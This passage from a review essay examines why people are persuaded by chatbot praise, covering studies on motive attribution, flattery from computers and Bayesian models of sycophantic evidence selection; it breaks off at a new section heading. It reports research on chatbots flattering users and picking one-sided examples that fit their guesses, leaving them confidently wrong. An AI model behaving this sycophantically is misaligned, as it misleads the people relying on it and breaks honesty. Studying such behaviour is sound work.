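Seeing no motive in a machine also changes how people respond to good and bad treatment. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2023) examined offers of products and services. When an offer was worse than expected, consumers were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from an AI agent rather than a human. When an offer was better than expected, they responded more positively to a human. The study found that people saw weaker intentions behind the AI's offers, so they didn't blame it for being selfish or credit it for being generous.

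In their summary of the work, Garvey and colleagues give the example of a passenger who takes an Uber into town and finds that the ride home costs three times as much. The passenger takes the higher price better from an AI than from a person, but responds more warmly to a person if the ride home is unexpectedly cheap.

The two sets of studies show the same pattern:

| What the customer receives | Motive people see in a human | Response to a machine compared with a human | Source |
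|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Selfish | More favourable | Chai and colleagues |
| Sincere praise | Kind | Less favourable | Chai and colleagues |
| Worse offer than expected | Selfish | More favourable | Garvey and colleagues |
| Better offer than expected | Kind | Less favourable | Garvey and colleagues |

Having no motive therefore helps a machine only where people would have suspected a human of selfishness. Where they would have seen goodwill, the machine does worse. Garvey and colleagues advise companies to use AI to deliver bad news, including negative evaluations and rejections, and to leave good news to humans. By that reasoning, a chatbot is most likely to outdo the friend when it tells the researcher that her experiment won't work. She can't blame its criticism on rivalry or a bad mood, but its praise lacks the warmth of her friend's.

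But offers are only partly comparable to praise. A cheap ride saves the passenger the same amount of money whoever set the price, so the motive affects only how grateful he feels. Praise is useful to the researcher only if it depends on the quality of her idea, and the speaker's motive is one of her few clues to whether it does. She could believe the chatbot's praise without feeling grateful for it. The offer studies support the claim that people see little motive in machines, but they didn't test whether people therefore conclude that a machine's praise is deserved.

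Making a machine more humanlike can lead people to attribute motives to it. Garvey and colleagues found that people responded better to a good offer from a humanlike robot than from a plain one, because they saw stronger intentions behind the offer. *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* (2025), which covers five experiments on selling, reports that humanlike robots seemed less sincere. It attributes this to persuasion knowledge, a person's recognition that someone is trying to persuade them, and how. The two findings are compatible if a human appearance makes people look for a motive and the situation determines which one they find. Both are harder to reconcile with the work of Chai and colleagues, who found that appearance made no difference to the motives people inferred.

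A chatbot has no face or body in a text conversation, but it talks much more like a person than a shop robot does. If the way it talks leads people to see intentions in it, they may see the friendly intentions of a helper or the selfish ones of a salesperson. A researcher who thinks of her chatbot as a supportive colleague believes it wants to encourage her, which is the same motive that makes her discount a friend's praise.

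### Feeling less judged

A chatbot's apparent lack of motive can also make it easier to talk to. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, ran six experiments with 3,341 employed American adults on emotional support after minor bad experiences, such as a rude remark. In a pilot survey, people expected AI to be much less capable than humans of judging someone negatively (3.76 versus 6.20 on a seven-point scale) and of empathy (2.69 versus 6.41).

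In the first experiment, 600 people imagined that they worked in a university bookstore and had arrived late because of a traffic jam. They heard a recording of their supervisor being rude to them and wrote about it to either a coworker or an AI system. Both groups then heard the same supportive reply. People who thought it came from the AI were less afraid that whoever replied thought badly of them (3.00 compared with 3.45 on a five-point scale, d = 0.44). They also reported less anxiety, stress and negative emotion.

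The second experiment, with 1,099 people, added a stranger from a support hotline. Fear of judgment averaged 2.80 with the AI, 3.12 with the stranger and 3.21 with the coworker, and the difference between the two humans was not statistically significant. Fear of judgment therefore differs from the discounting of a friend's praise. The researcher discounts her friend's praise because of their relationship, so she should discount a stranger's less. The participants feared judgment about as much from a stranger as from a coworker, so their fear depended on whether the support giver was human.

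In the third experiment, participants had live conversations about their own experiences with either another participant or a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. People again felt less judged by the AI (d = 0.43), but the two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, stress or negative emotion. Each person received a different reply this time, so the quality of the support varied much more.

The other three experiments concerned empathy. In one, all 499 participants talked to the same GPT-4o chatbot, but some believed they were talking to a trained person at a hotline. Those who knew it was an AI rated its empathy further above their expectations (72 compared with 65 on a scale where 50 meant "as expected"). The pattern was the same in a similar experiment with 294 people, where those who knew they were talking to an AI also considered the support more effective (d = 0.33). In the third,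 401 people talked to either a human or the chatbot, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how effective they thought the support was.

None of these experiments measured whether people believed what the support giver told them. Feeling unjudged could even be a reason to doubt praise, because approval carries no information if the source would never disapprove of anything. A researcher who finds the chatbot comforting because it can't think badly of her should be wary when it praises her idea. But she may see judging her as different from judging her work. If she believes the chatbot would notice a flaw in her design without thinking less of her, she can be comfortable with it and still take its praise seriously.

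People may be comfortable confiding in a source that seems to have no stake in the outcome and still ignore its advice. SERVSIG (2026), a network of researchers who study services, reports that consumers are more likely to follow a robot's advice when they feel accountable to someone, for instance because the robot gives the advice on behalf of a human.

Feeling unjudged could still give a chatbot's praise more influence by leading people to hear it earlier. Some of the people Hobbs and colleagues surveyed took questions to chatbots because they feared that humans would criticise or mock them. A researcher who feels the same about a half-formed idea may show it to a chatbot before anyone else. She then has no other opinion to compare with its praise, and imagining a colleague's response may discourage her from ever asking for one. No experiment described here tested this.

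People who expect a chatbot to be cold might also be surprised when it praises an idea enthusiastically, and conclude that the idea must be unusually good, as they might after a compliment from a harsh referee. This effect should fade with use, because people who talk to an assistant every day soon learn that it is enthusiastic about many things. Raveendhran and Foulk likewise expect people's beliefs about AI to change with experience, which could shrink the differences they measured.

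They also acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether people feel less judged because they think AI can't judge them or because they think it doesn't want to. These two beliefs have opposite implications for praise. If a chatbot can't form opinions, the researcher should ignore its praise, but if it can assess her idea and doesn't care whether she is pleased, it is the kind of assessor she is looking for.

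## The view that flattery works whatever its source

The objectivity and no-motive explanations both depend on people judging the source of praise before they decide how much of it to believe. According to the main rival explanation, people rarely do this. They want to think well of themselves and their ideas, so they accept good news about either without asking much about where it came from. On this view, the chatbot persuades the researcher just as a flattering colleague would, and her belief that computers are objective may be only a justification she thinks of afterwards.

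### Why people want to believe praise

Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, list several reasons why flattery succeeds. It is pleasant to hear and raises self-esteem. People find it hard not to like someone who thinks highly of them, and they feel they owe that person something. Most people already think well of themselves, so a compliment matches their own opinion and they often don't consider the flatterer's motives. Apart from the sense of debt, none of this obviously requires the flatterer to be human.

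Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, combined the results of earlier studies of ingratiation, which means trying to make someone like you by flattery, favours or agreement. Ingratiation made people like the ingratiator more, but improved their evaluations of the ingratiator's performance only slightly. Both effects depended on how obvious the attempt was and on whether the rater was its target or an observer.

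Roos Vonk writes in the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* that observers tend to notice ingratiation quickly, while its targets are less suspicious because they are happy to hear the praise. The ingratiator is also often unaware of ingratiating, so neither side has much reason to examine the praise closely. Rogers and colleagues cite experiments that Vonk published in 2002 as evidence that observers are more likely than targets to suspect a selfish motive. In their own studies, with a total of 4,612 participants, people who saw a leader do favours for a flatterer often concluded that the leader was naive.

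This difference is some of the best evidence that praise persuades partly because people want to believe it. The target and the observer hear the same words from the same person, so how neutral the source seems can't easily explain why they disagree. But Chan and Sengupta found in *Observing flattery* that people who watch someone else receive an apparently sincere compliment compare themselves with that person and react negatively, even if their considered opinion of the flatterer is positive. Envy may therefore explain some of the observers' scepticism.

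A similar comparison would be useful for chatbots. Suppose the researcher shows the chatbot's reply to a colleague who knows the field as well as she does. He should be about as convinced as she is if the reply persuades her because it comes from a neutral machine, but harder to convince if it persuades her because she wants it to be true.

### Praise that people knew was empty

In *Silicon sycophants*, the classic experiment on flattery by computers, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a cooperative task with a computer that gave each person one of three kinds of feedback. One group received "sincere praise", which they believed depended on how well they had done. Another received "flattery", which they knew had nothing to do with their performance. The third received generic feedback without praise.

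Compared with the generic-feedback group, the people who received flattery were in a better mood, thought they had performed better, enjoyed the interaction more and had a higher opinion of the computer. They responded much like the people who received sincere praise.

The objectivity explanation doesn't fit these results well. Feedback that has nothing to do with performance has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change people's opinion of their work, however neutral they think computers are. They know this computer hasn't assessed them. Yet they rated their own performance higher after receiving it. The objectivity explanation also predicts that sincere praise works much better than flattery, since only sincere praise seemed to come from an assessment.

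However, the experiment had only about 14 people in each group. If sincere praise raised ratings by half a standard deviation more than flattery, a medium effect, a comparison of two groups that size would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. The experiment could therefore have missed a real advantage for sincere praise. Small samples also tend to exaggerate the effects they do detect. With 14 people per group, a difference must be nearly 0.8 standard deviations to reach statistical significance, so the true effect of flattery is probably smaller than the one Fogg and Nass observed.

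The outcomes were also ratings that people gave soon after a pleasant or neutral experience. Someone in a good mood may rate herself more highly without changing her mind about anything she would act on. Ratings of the computer are even harder to interpret, because people can be polite to machines. In another experiment from Nass's laboratory, people who had worked with a computer rated it more favourably when that same computer asked for the ratings than when they answered on a different computer or on paper. The way they were asked presumably didn't change their opinion of the computer, so some of the approval was politeness.

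### Flattery that people see through

Flattery from humans can also work on people who recognise it. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) published experiments on this in 2010. HKUST's *The Business of Emotion* describes one in which 55 students read a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. The researchers recorded the students' instant and more considered reactions to the store. Three days later they asked again about the students' attitudes and whether they intended to shop there.

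According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, the store's advertisement praised readers' sense of style, and participants overwhelmingly recognised it as flattery meant to sell clothes. They allowed for this in their considered opinion of the store, as the discounting principle predicts. But their instant reaction was more favourable and better predicted whether they said they would buy something or join the store's club. A summary from the journal, quoted in *Flattery Will Get You Somewhere*, adds that the instant reaction had more influence later and held up better when challenged.

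Chan and Sengupta call these two responses the explicit and implicit attitudes. The implicit attitude forms first and automatically. The explicit attitude comes from thinking about the store's motive and correcting for it, but the correction doesn't erase the implicit attitude. The researcher may likewise discount her friend's praise and still find the idea a bit more exciting than she did before.

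Another experiment tested whether people's wish to feel good about themselves explains the effect. Some participants first wrote about a part of their personality they would like to change, and others wrote about a trait they valued. Flattery then had a stronger effect on the implicit attitudes of people who had criticised themselves and a weaker effect on those who had affirmed themselves. This supports the idea that praise works partly by meeting a need. If the same is true of chatbots, their praise should affect the researcher most just after a journal has rejected her paper, even though her view of how objective computers are would not have changed.

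However, these experiments mainly measured attitudes towards the flatterer. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* reports that people also felt better about themselves after insincere compliments, but that is different from believing that they had an eye for fashion. People can also decide what to buy on a vague good feeling, whereas a researcher choosing her next experiment usually has to give reasons, so her considered opinion, the kind that people did correct, may matter more.

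### Computers as social actors

In the early 1990s, Nass and his colleagues proposed an explanation for why flattery from a computer would work like flattery from a person, which became known as "computers are social actors", or CASA. According to CASA, people apply the rules of human conversation to any machine that shows enough signs of being human, such as using language, responding to what people do or filling a role that a person would normally fill, all of which a chatbot does.

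Nass's method was to take a finding about how people treat each other and replace one of the people with a computer. Nass and Yen give an example in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* involving Clippy, the unpopular animated paperclip that offered help in Microsoft Office. Research suggested that unpopular people can make friends by finding a shared scapegoat, so a redesigned Clippy asked users whether its help had been useful. If they clicked "no", it acted angry and suggested complaining to Microsoft.

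Researchers disagree about why people respond socially to machines. Nass favoured mindlessness, the explanation that people react to social cues automatically, out of lifelong habit, without considering whether they are dealing with a person. The alternative is anthropomorphism, in which people think the machine has human characteristics such as feelings or intentions.

The two explanations have different consequences for praise. If the response is an automatic habit, reminding the researcher that a chatbot is only a program shouldn't weaken the effect much, because she already knows that. If the response depends on seeing the chatbot as humanlike, such reminders should weaken it, and praise should become more powerful as the chatbot's voice and manner become more human.

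#### Tests with a trivia game

Eun-Ju Lee, a communication researcher at Seoul National University and a former student of Nass, tested both explanations. In her experiments, people played a trivia game with a computer that gave some players plain feedback and praised others. Xu, Chen and Huang (2022) set out her reasoning in *Deep mind in social responses to technologies*. If anthropomorphism is responsible, flattery should have more effect from a humanlike character than as plain text. Mindlessness would instead make flattery more effective on people who think less critically or are distracted.

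Neither explanation was well supported. Flattery from more humanlike agents had no greater effect, which counts against anthropomorphism. Distracted people became more suspicious of the computer's feedback, the opposite of what mindlessness predicts. Less analytical thinkers did respond more strongly to the computer as a social being, but Lee considered this ambiguous because someone can have little interest in analysis without being mindless.

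Another of Lee's experiments, *The more humanlike, the better?* (2010), compared recorded human speech with a synthetic voice. Again, the human voice didn't strengthen the effect of flattery. But people who were less analytical or relied more on intuition, and only those people, rated the computer more positively and followed its suggestions more often when it had the human voice. This effect came from the voice, not the flattery, and is one of the few results in this literature on influence as well as opinion.

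Later work tends to support the mindlessness explanation. Xu and colleagues asked 834 people about various technologies and used multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that turns judgments of difference into a map on which similar things lie close together. This let them infer what people were responding to without asking directly. They concluded that mindlessness explained people's sense of dealing with a social being and their trust in the technologies better than deliberate anthropomorphism did. The study wasn't about flattery, so it supports the general account more than its application to praise.

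Kim and Sundar, in *Anthropomorphism of computers* (2012), suggest that people may treat computers as human without consciously believing that they are. Participants in their study denied treating an interactive website as humanlike but still attributed personal qualities to it. A user who insists that a chatbot is "just software" may therefore still respond to its compliments as if a person had made them.

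### Weaker and missing effects

Lee's experiments broadly reproduced the effect Fogg and Nass had found, but not every study has found it. In *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children* (Chiasson, 2004), a master's thesis, children and adults played a guessing game on a computer that gave either praise or neutral feedback. Related experiments covered politeness and teamwork. Chiasson found little evidence that the social elements made any difference to the children, who liked the programs with or without them. Praise can't raise ratings much when they are already high, and Chiasson accepts that the effects may have been real but too small to detect. She still advises designers that text praise isn't useful for children.

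The evidence that computer flattery works is stronger than the evidence that it works as well as human flattery. Fogg and Nass had no group that received the same praise from a human, and instead compared their results with earlier psychological findings on human flattery. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) point out that many studies of social responses to computers lack a human comparison group. Studies that included one tended to find considerably weaker social behaviour towards computers, apparently even when the computer and the human had identical features.

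This suggests that "whatever its source" is too strong. Flattery may exploit the same weakness whether it comes from a person or a machine, but work better from a person. Lew and Walther (2023) found a similar difference in online shopping chats, where they varied how quickly and relevantly the seller's side replied and whether it was a human or a chatbot. Quick, relevant replies made both equally credible, but people consistently found the chatbots less socially attractive. If praise persuades mainly by making people like its source, a chatbot should be at a disadvantage. But if the source only needs to be credible, a fluent chatbot can match a human without any special reputation for objectivity.

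### Combining social responses with the machine heuristic

CASA and the machine heuristic seem to contradict each other. Researchers use the machine heuristic to explain why people respond differently to machines and humans, and CASA to explain why they respond in the same way. Lee discusses the problem in an interview with Lin and Chang (2025) in *Minding the source*. People rely on mental shortcuts most when they aren't thinking hard, so the machine heuristic should affect them most then. But according to CASA, that is when they forget the difference between a machine and a person.

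Her solution, published in *Human Communication Research* in 2024, is that people use the machine heuristic only when they pay attention to the source. Normally they don't, and they respond to a machine much as they would to a person. Their beliefs about machines affect their judgment only when something unexpected makes them notice what they are dealing with.

Suppose the researcher is chatting about her experiment and the chatbot calls the idea exciting. The compliment is ordinary, so she takes it as she would one from anyone. Then the chatbot praises a control group that her design doesn't have, and the mistake reminds her that she is talking to a program. Her reaction now depends on what she believes about programs. She may still trust its overall verdict if she thinks they are impartial, or dismiss everything it has said if she thinks they are poor at judging nuance.

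The theory would explain why source labels so often make little difference, as in the study of tweets by Jung and colleagues, because people can know the source without thinking about it. The theory also gives perceived objectivity a smaller role in the effect of praise than the objectivity explanation does. Favourable replies from chatbots are so common that they rarely surprise users, who would usually have no reason to apply the rule that machines are neutral.

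Lee told her interviewer that the theory still needed testing and that she was ready for parts of it to fail. An obvious difficulty is that almost any result can be made to fit, since one can say people were attending to the source whenever a label changes their ratings and weren't whenever it doesn't. A fair test would have to measure attention to the source separately, or create it by having the chatbot do something unexpected for a random half of users.

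### What each explanation predicts

Two simple experiments would help separate the explanations. In one, everyone reads the same praise for their own work, but half believe a chatbot wrote it and half believe a person did. In the other, everyone knows the praise comes from a chatbot, but half first read a warning that chatbots tend to flatter.

| Explanation | Praise relabelled as a person's | Warning that the chatbot flatters |
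|---|---|---|
| People think machines are objective | Persuades less | Trust and influence both fall |
| People see no motive in a machine | Persuades less if the person has a reason to be kind | Both fall, if the warning gives the chatbot or its maker a reason to please |
| Flattery works whatever its source | Persuades about as much, or more | Trust falls, but much of the influence remains |
| The praise looks like evidence | Persuades about as much | Trust falls, but influence falls little if the reasons still seem good |
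| Lee's combined theory | Makes little difference unless something draws attention to the source | Depends on what people believe about machines once they think about them |

If a chatbot's praise is relabelled as coming from a person, the no-motive explanation predicts that the effect depends on who that person is. Praise attributed to a friend should persuade less, because a friend has a reason to be kind. An anonymous reviewer has much less reason, so attributing the praise to one should make little difference. The objectivity explanation predicts that the praise will persuade less in both cases, because neither source is a machine.

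The prediction that praise keeps influencing people after they stop trusting its source comes from Fogg and Nass and from Chan and Sengupta. Fogg and Nass in effect gave the strongest possible warning, that the praise meant nothing, and people's ratings of their own work still rose. A vague notice that a chatbot "may be biased" should weaken the effect even less. But a warning could correct the researcher's considered opinion of her idea even if she still feels pleased, so an experiment has to measure what she now believes and intends to do, as well as whether she trusts the chatbot.

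Neither experiment can easily distinguish the flattery explanation from the view that praise persuades because it looks like evidence. Offering praise without reasons would distinguish them, because people who simply enjoy praise should still respond to a bare "great idea". Testing criticism would also help. If people believe a chatbot because it seems objective, they should also give its criticism more weight than a person's, whereas people who believe what they want to hear should resist criticism from either.

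## The view that praise persuades because it looks like evidence

A chatbot usually gives reasons for its praise, such as a gap in earlier work that the idea would fill or a similar study that succeeded. Good reasons ought to change people's minds, so the praise could persuade the researcher even if she were neither vain nor in awe of machines. On this view, she reasons sensibly, but the chatbot has fitted the evidence to what she already thinks.

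Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* discusses two studies in which language models changed people's positions, and reports that evidence and argument were crucial in both. Those models were meant to persuade, but Batista and Griffiths (2026) write in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a chatbot that merely goes along with its user can have a similar effect. They point out that a chatbot will probably agree with a user who asks whether films are getting longer and with one who asks whether they are getting shorter, and may give each of them true examples.

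### How fitting examples mislead a careful listener

Suppose someone is trying to work out a rule from examples. She has several possible rules in mind, believes each to some degree, and tells a chatbot one of them, which Batista and Griffiths call h\*. An unbiased assistant would ignore h\* and take its next example from the world. A sycophantic one samples from p(d|h\*), meaning that it produces each example d as often as one would expect to see it if h\* were true. The listener doesn't know this. She treats the example as independent evidence and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs:

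new belief in h = p(d|h) × old belief in h ÷ p(d)

Here h is any of the rules she is considering, and p(d) is how likely she thought the example was before she saw it.

Now imagine many listeners who start with the same beliefs. Batista and Griffiths assume that they name rules in proportion to how strongly they believe them, so if everyone gives a rule a 30% chance, 30% of them name it. The share of listeners who then see example d is exactly p(d), because the same beliefs that produced their expectations also produced the examples. Their average new belief is the sum, over all possible examples, of the belief each example leads to multiplied by the share of listeners who see it:

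average new belief in h = sum of [p(d|h) × old belief in h ÷ p(d)] × p(d) = old belief in h

The two p(d) terms cancel, and the values of p(d|h) add up to 1 because some example must appear. The average therefore does not change, however long the conversations last. The chatbot has only repeated the listeners' own beliefs to them, so as a group they learn nothing about the world.

Someone who keeps naming the same rule, h\*, sees one example after another that fits it, and each example makes the other rules seem less likely to her. She ends up almost certain of h\*, although her only grounds for it are what she knew before the conversation. Other listeners become just as certain of other rules, so these changes cancel out in the average. If the examples were unbiased, everyone would gradually become confident in the true rule, provided they had considered it.

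### An example with number triples

In an illustrative game, the listener is considering two rules for sets of three numbers. "Even numbers rising by 2" fits 10 triples, and "any even numbers" fits 100, including those 10. She gives each rule a 50% chance and assumes that every example comes at random from the triples that fit the true rule, an assumption psychologists call strong sampling. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* uses the same formula, in which the probability of a fitting example is 1 divided by the number of examples that fit. The triple 8-10-12 therefore has a probability of 1 in 10 under the narrow rule and 1 in 100 under the broad one, a likelihood ratio of 10.

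She tells the chatbot that she suspects the narrow rule, and it offers 8-10-12. Her odds rise from 1:1 to 10:1, a belief of 91%. A second fitting triple raises them to 100:1, or 99%. But if the chatbot picks triples to fit her guess, it would have offered a fitting one whichever rule was true. The real likelihood ratio is 1, so a listener who knows how the chatbot chose the triples stays at 50%.

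The table shows what happens to 100 naive listeners after one example if the true rule is "any even numbers".

| How the chatbot picks the triple | Listeners at 91% for the narrow rule | Listeners at 0% | Average belief in the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| To fit the listener's guess; half name each rule | 55 | 45 | 50% |
| To fit the listener's guess; all name the narrow rule | 100 | 0 | 91% |
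| At random from the true rule | 10 | 90 | 9% |

Suppose 50 of 100 listeners name the narrow rule and 50 name the broad one. All 50 who name the narrow rule see a triple that fits it, and by chance 5 of the others also see a triple that fits the narrow rule. The average doesn't move, as the derivation predicts. If everyone names the narrow rule, perhaps because it comes to mind first, the average moves well away from the truth. A group that makes no progress is therefore a fairly mild case.

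### When the listener suspects a bias

The listener who stays at 50% knows exactly how the chatbot picks its examples, but real users have to guess. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a user who updates her beliefs perfectly. In each round she stated an opinion, and the chatbot either reported a random piece of evidence or made whichever claim would best support her opinion. The paper counted how often she became at least 99% sure of something false.

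A user who took the chatbot to be impartial did so in half the conversations when it always catered to her and could make things up. The rate was lower when the chatbot could mention only true facts, but it still rose with sycophancy because the chatbot could choose which facts to mention.

Chandra and colleagues then gave the user a correct understanding of how a sycophantic chatbot works, but left her to infer how sycophantic this one was. She was misled much less often. She easily detected extreme sycophancy, but a moderately sycophantic chatbot still misled her more often than an impartial one did. True but one-sided evidence misled this wary user more than fabricated evidence did, probably because the bias was harder to spot.

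The remaining danger is small for a user who understands the chatbot correctly. If she starts at 50%, the mathematics of updating implies that she can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought equally likely. Most of the damage in the simulations came from simulated users assuming that the chatbot was impartial.

### The number-rule experiment

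Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. They adapted a 1960 task by the psychologist Peter Wason. Everyone saw the triple 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then supplied another triple, and the game continued for three rounds. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. If someone guessed "increases by 2", the triple 8-10-12 would support the guess and 2-8-14 would disprove it.

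Five groups used chatbots with different instructions:

| Instructions to the chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Show random even triples | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Show even triples that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% | Not reported |
| Show even triples that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
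| Run the game, with no guidance on triples (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as people who saw random triples, yet finished more confident than they began. Among participants who failed to find the rule, confidence rose by an average of 10.5 points if the triples fitted their guesses and fell by 15.8 if the triples contradicted them.

The results for discovery are more mixed than those for confidence. The gap between random triples and the default chatbot is large and statistically clear, but Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison. They had predicted that people would find the rule less often with fitting triples than with contradictory ones, but that difference was not significant.

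Dropout was also higher in the random group, where 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting triples. Random triples may have driven away people who were struggling, which would make the group's results look better than they should. But dropout can't explain the whole gap. Even if a fifth of the random group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the group's success rate would still be about 24%, four times the default chatbot's. If the 16.1% had finished with their confidence unchanged, the average fall in confidence would still be about 48 points.

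The enthusiastic chatbot tests the rival view that people believe praise because they enjoy it. It was instructed to make participants feel intelligent and correct, with no mention of which triples to show. If warmth made the rule harder to discover, this group should have done worst. The group found the rule twice as often as the default group, but that difference could easily be chance, so there is no sign that extra warmth made discovery harder. Rathje and colleagues (2025) similarly found that one-sided facts made people more certain, while validation made them enjoy the conversation more.

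But a number triple isn't praise, and nobody in the experiment had much at stake. A single triple can also refute a guess outright, which rarely happens to a research idea. The closest equivalent for the researcher is a chatbot that tells her about three studies where a similar method worked and leaves out two where it failed.

Nobody had told the default chatbot to confirm people's guesses. Batista and Griffiths suggest that, besides the effects of training on human ratings, a model may treat a request for help as a request for verification. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often shift towards a claim whether or not the user makes it, so a chatbot may find support for the researcher's hypothesis just because it appears in the conversation.

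### Trust in machines or in any informant

The listener's only mistake in the derivation is to assume that the assistant's choice of examples doesn't depend on what she told it. This assumption is a formal version of the belief that the assistant is objective, so the evidence view and the objectivity explanation agree to that extent. But the objectivity explanation also requires people to make this assumption more readily about a machine than about a person, which the derivation doesn't cover.

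People can make the same error even when they know a source is biased. Enke (*What You See Is All There Is*, 2020) had a computer draw six numbers and asked people to estimate their average. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them mainly numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess. They knew it would do this, and had to answer questions about the procedure correctly before they could start.

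In one round, most participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Each of the two hidden numbers had to be 50, 70 or 90, so a reasonable person would count each as 70 and estimate 110. The median estimate was 120, compared with 110 in a group that saw a 70 in place of each hidden number. Many participants averaged only the numbers they saw, even after feedback on earlier rounds. Reminding participants to think about the numbers they couldn't see cut the error by about half, which suggests that the missing numbers hadn't come to mind.

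Participants knew the computer wasn't neutral, so faith in its neutrality can't explain this. The researcher may likewise fail to ask what a chatbot left out, even with no opinion on whether machines are objective.

Enke's source was a computer, but people also make too little allowance for selection when humans choose the evidence. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, had one participant choose which evidence to show another. The sender could disclose one or three items from a pool of up to 50, and earned more if the receiver guessed higher. Receivers became more sceptical when senders had more evidence to choose from, but their guesses were too high in every version of the game. Degan, Li and Xie (2023), in *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, also found that decision-makers didn't allow enough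 for a human persuader's manipulation of the evidence. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong neglect of selection even without a persuader, among people who were learning from the results of other people's investments.

Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues (2021), however, argue in *The Intentional Selection Assumption* that people often treat the options another person gives them as deliberately chosen, and draw conclusions from the choice. They cite a word-learning experiment in which people generalised differently from the same examples depending on whether the person who supplied them knew the word. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* likewise concludes that people's inferences from examples depend heavily on how they think the examples arose. People might therefore ask why a friend mentioned particular studies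 but not think to ask the same about a chatbot.

Thinking about how evidence was selected doesn't always make people sceptical, though. A pupil who believes that a teacher picked examples to illustrate a rule should learn more from them than from random ones. If the researcher sees the chatbot as a teacher who knows her field and picked the most relevant studies for her, one-sided evidence will mislead her as badly as if she thought the chatbot was neutral. She will wrongly assume that it chose the studies to inform her, when it chose them to match her hypothesis.

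The experiments with human senders also suggest that she discounts her friend only so far. She ignores his verdict because he would praise anything. But if he names three successful studies that resemble hers, those studies exist whatever his motive, and she may not wonder about the ones he didn't name. She would probably allow for his selection a little, as the receivers in the study by Farina and colleagues did, but not enough. Perceived objectivity can explain only how much more she trusts a chatbot than she would trust her friend if he cited the same studies. Batista and Griffiths had no group that got its triples from a human, so their experiment can't show whether this extra trust exists or how large it is.

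### Advice that moves people away from their first opinion

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that consulting a chatbot moved people away from the choice they already leaned towards, the opposite of what we would expect if chatbots supplied only confirming evidence. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how much to invest in shares. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made each decision either without advice or after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

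The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. All 54 other models the researchers tested on the same opening messages also gave more supporting than opposing considerations. Yet the chatbot's advice brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Their average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart without advice, and the chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

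This is probably because people learn more from points they have overlooked, and they are more likely to have overlooked points against their own view. One participant was leaning towards taking on more paid counting jobs. The chatbot agreed that this could raise their earnings, but warned that repetitive tasks can feel longer than expected. Suppose a chatbot similarly gives the researcher three reasons to run her experiment and two reasons not to. If she had already thought of all three reasons in favour but neither objection, only the objections are new to her, even though the reply is mostly favourable.

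Sycophancy still had an effect. Another version of the chatbot had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning, and 77% of the considerations it raised were supportive. With this version, the gap between the two sides was about the same as with no advice. Of the three measures of sycophancy, the share of supporting arguments best predicted how advice changed people's choices, and flattery was the weakest predictor. This favours the evidence view over the view that flattery itself persuades, although the three measures are hard to separate because they tend to rise together.

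The chatbot's effect on choices was also about the same whether or not people named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI. If its influence depended on people believing it was neutral, those worried about flattery should have responded less. But this is only modest evidence against the objectivity explanation, because someone can worry about flattery in general and not notice it in a particular reply.

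Conlon and Schwardmann do agree with Batista and Griffiths about certainty. The ordinary chatbot made people 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more certain of their choices. Some of this added certainty was justified, because their errors on questions with a correct answer also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version increased certainty more but seems to have reduced errors less.

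The two experiments differ mainly in how much contrary evidence reached people. In the number game, a triple that fitted a participant's guess gave no hint of the triples that didn't. In ordinary advice, the chatbot usually mentions some drawbacks. How much the chatbot's reasons mislead the researcher therefore depends on whether they include the most serious objections to her idea. She can't tell that from the reply unless she already knows the objections. She also cares about her idea, whereas few participants probably cared much about a leaning they had formed a minute earlier. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could have a stronger effect on decisions that involve people's identity or ego.

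## Does praise persuade more when people believe a machine gave it?

The objectivity explanation predicts that praise will persuade people less if they think a person wrote it. Experimenters can test this by keeping the words the same and changing only the source label, which attributes the message to an AI or a person.

The closest test so far is in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and her colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They ran three experiments on conflicts between people, with 2,405 participants in the United States. The replies judged whether participants had behaved well, not the quality of their work.

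### The same reply from a person and from an AI

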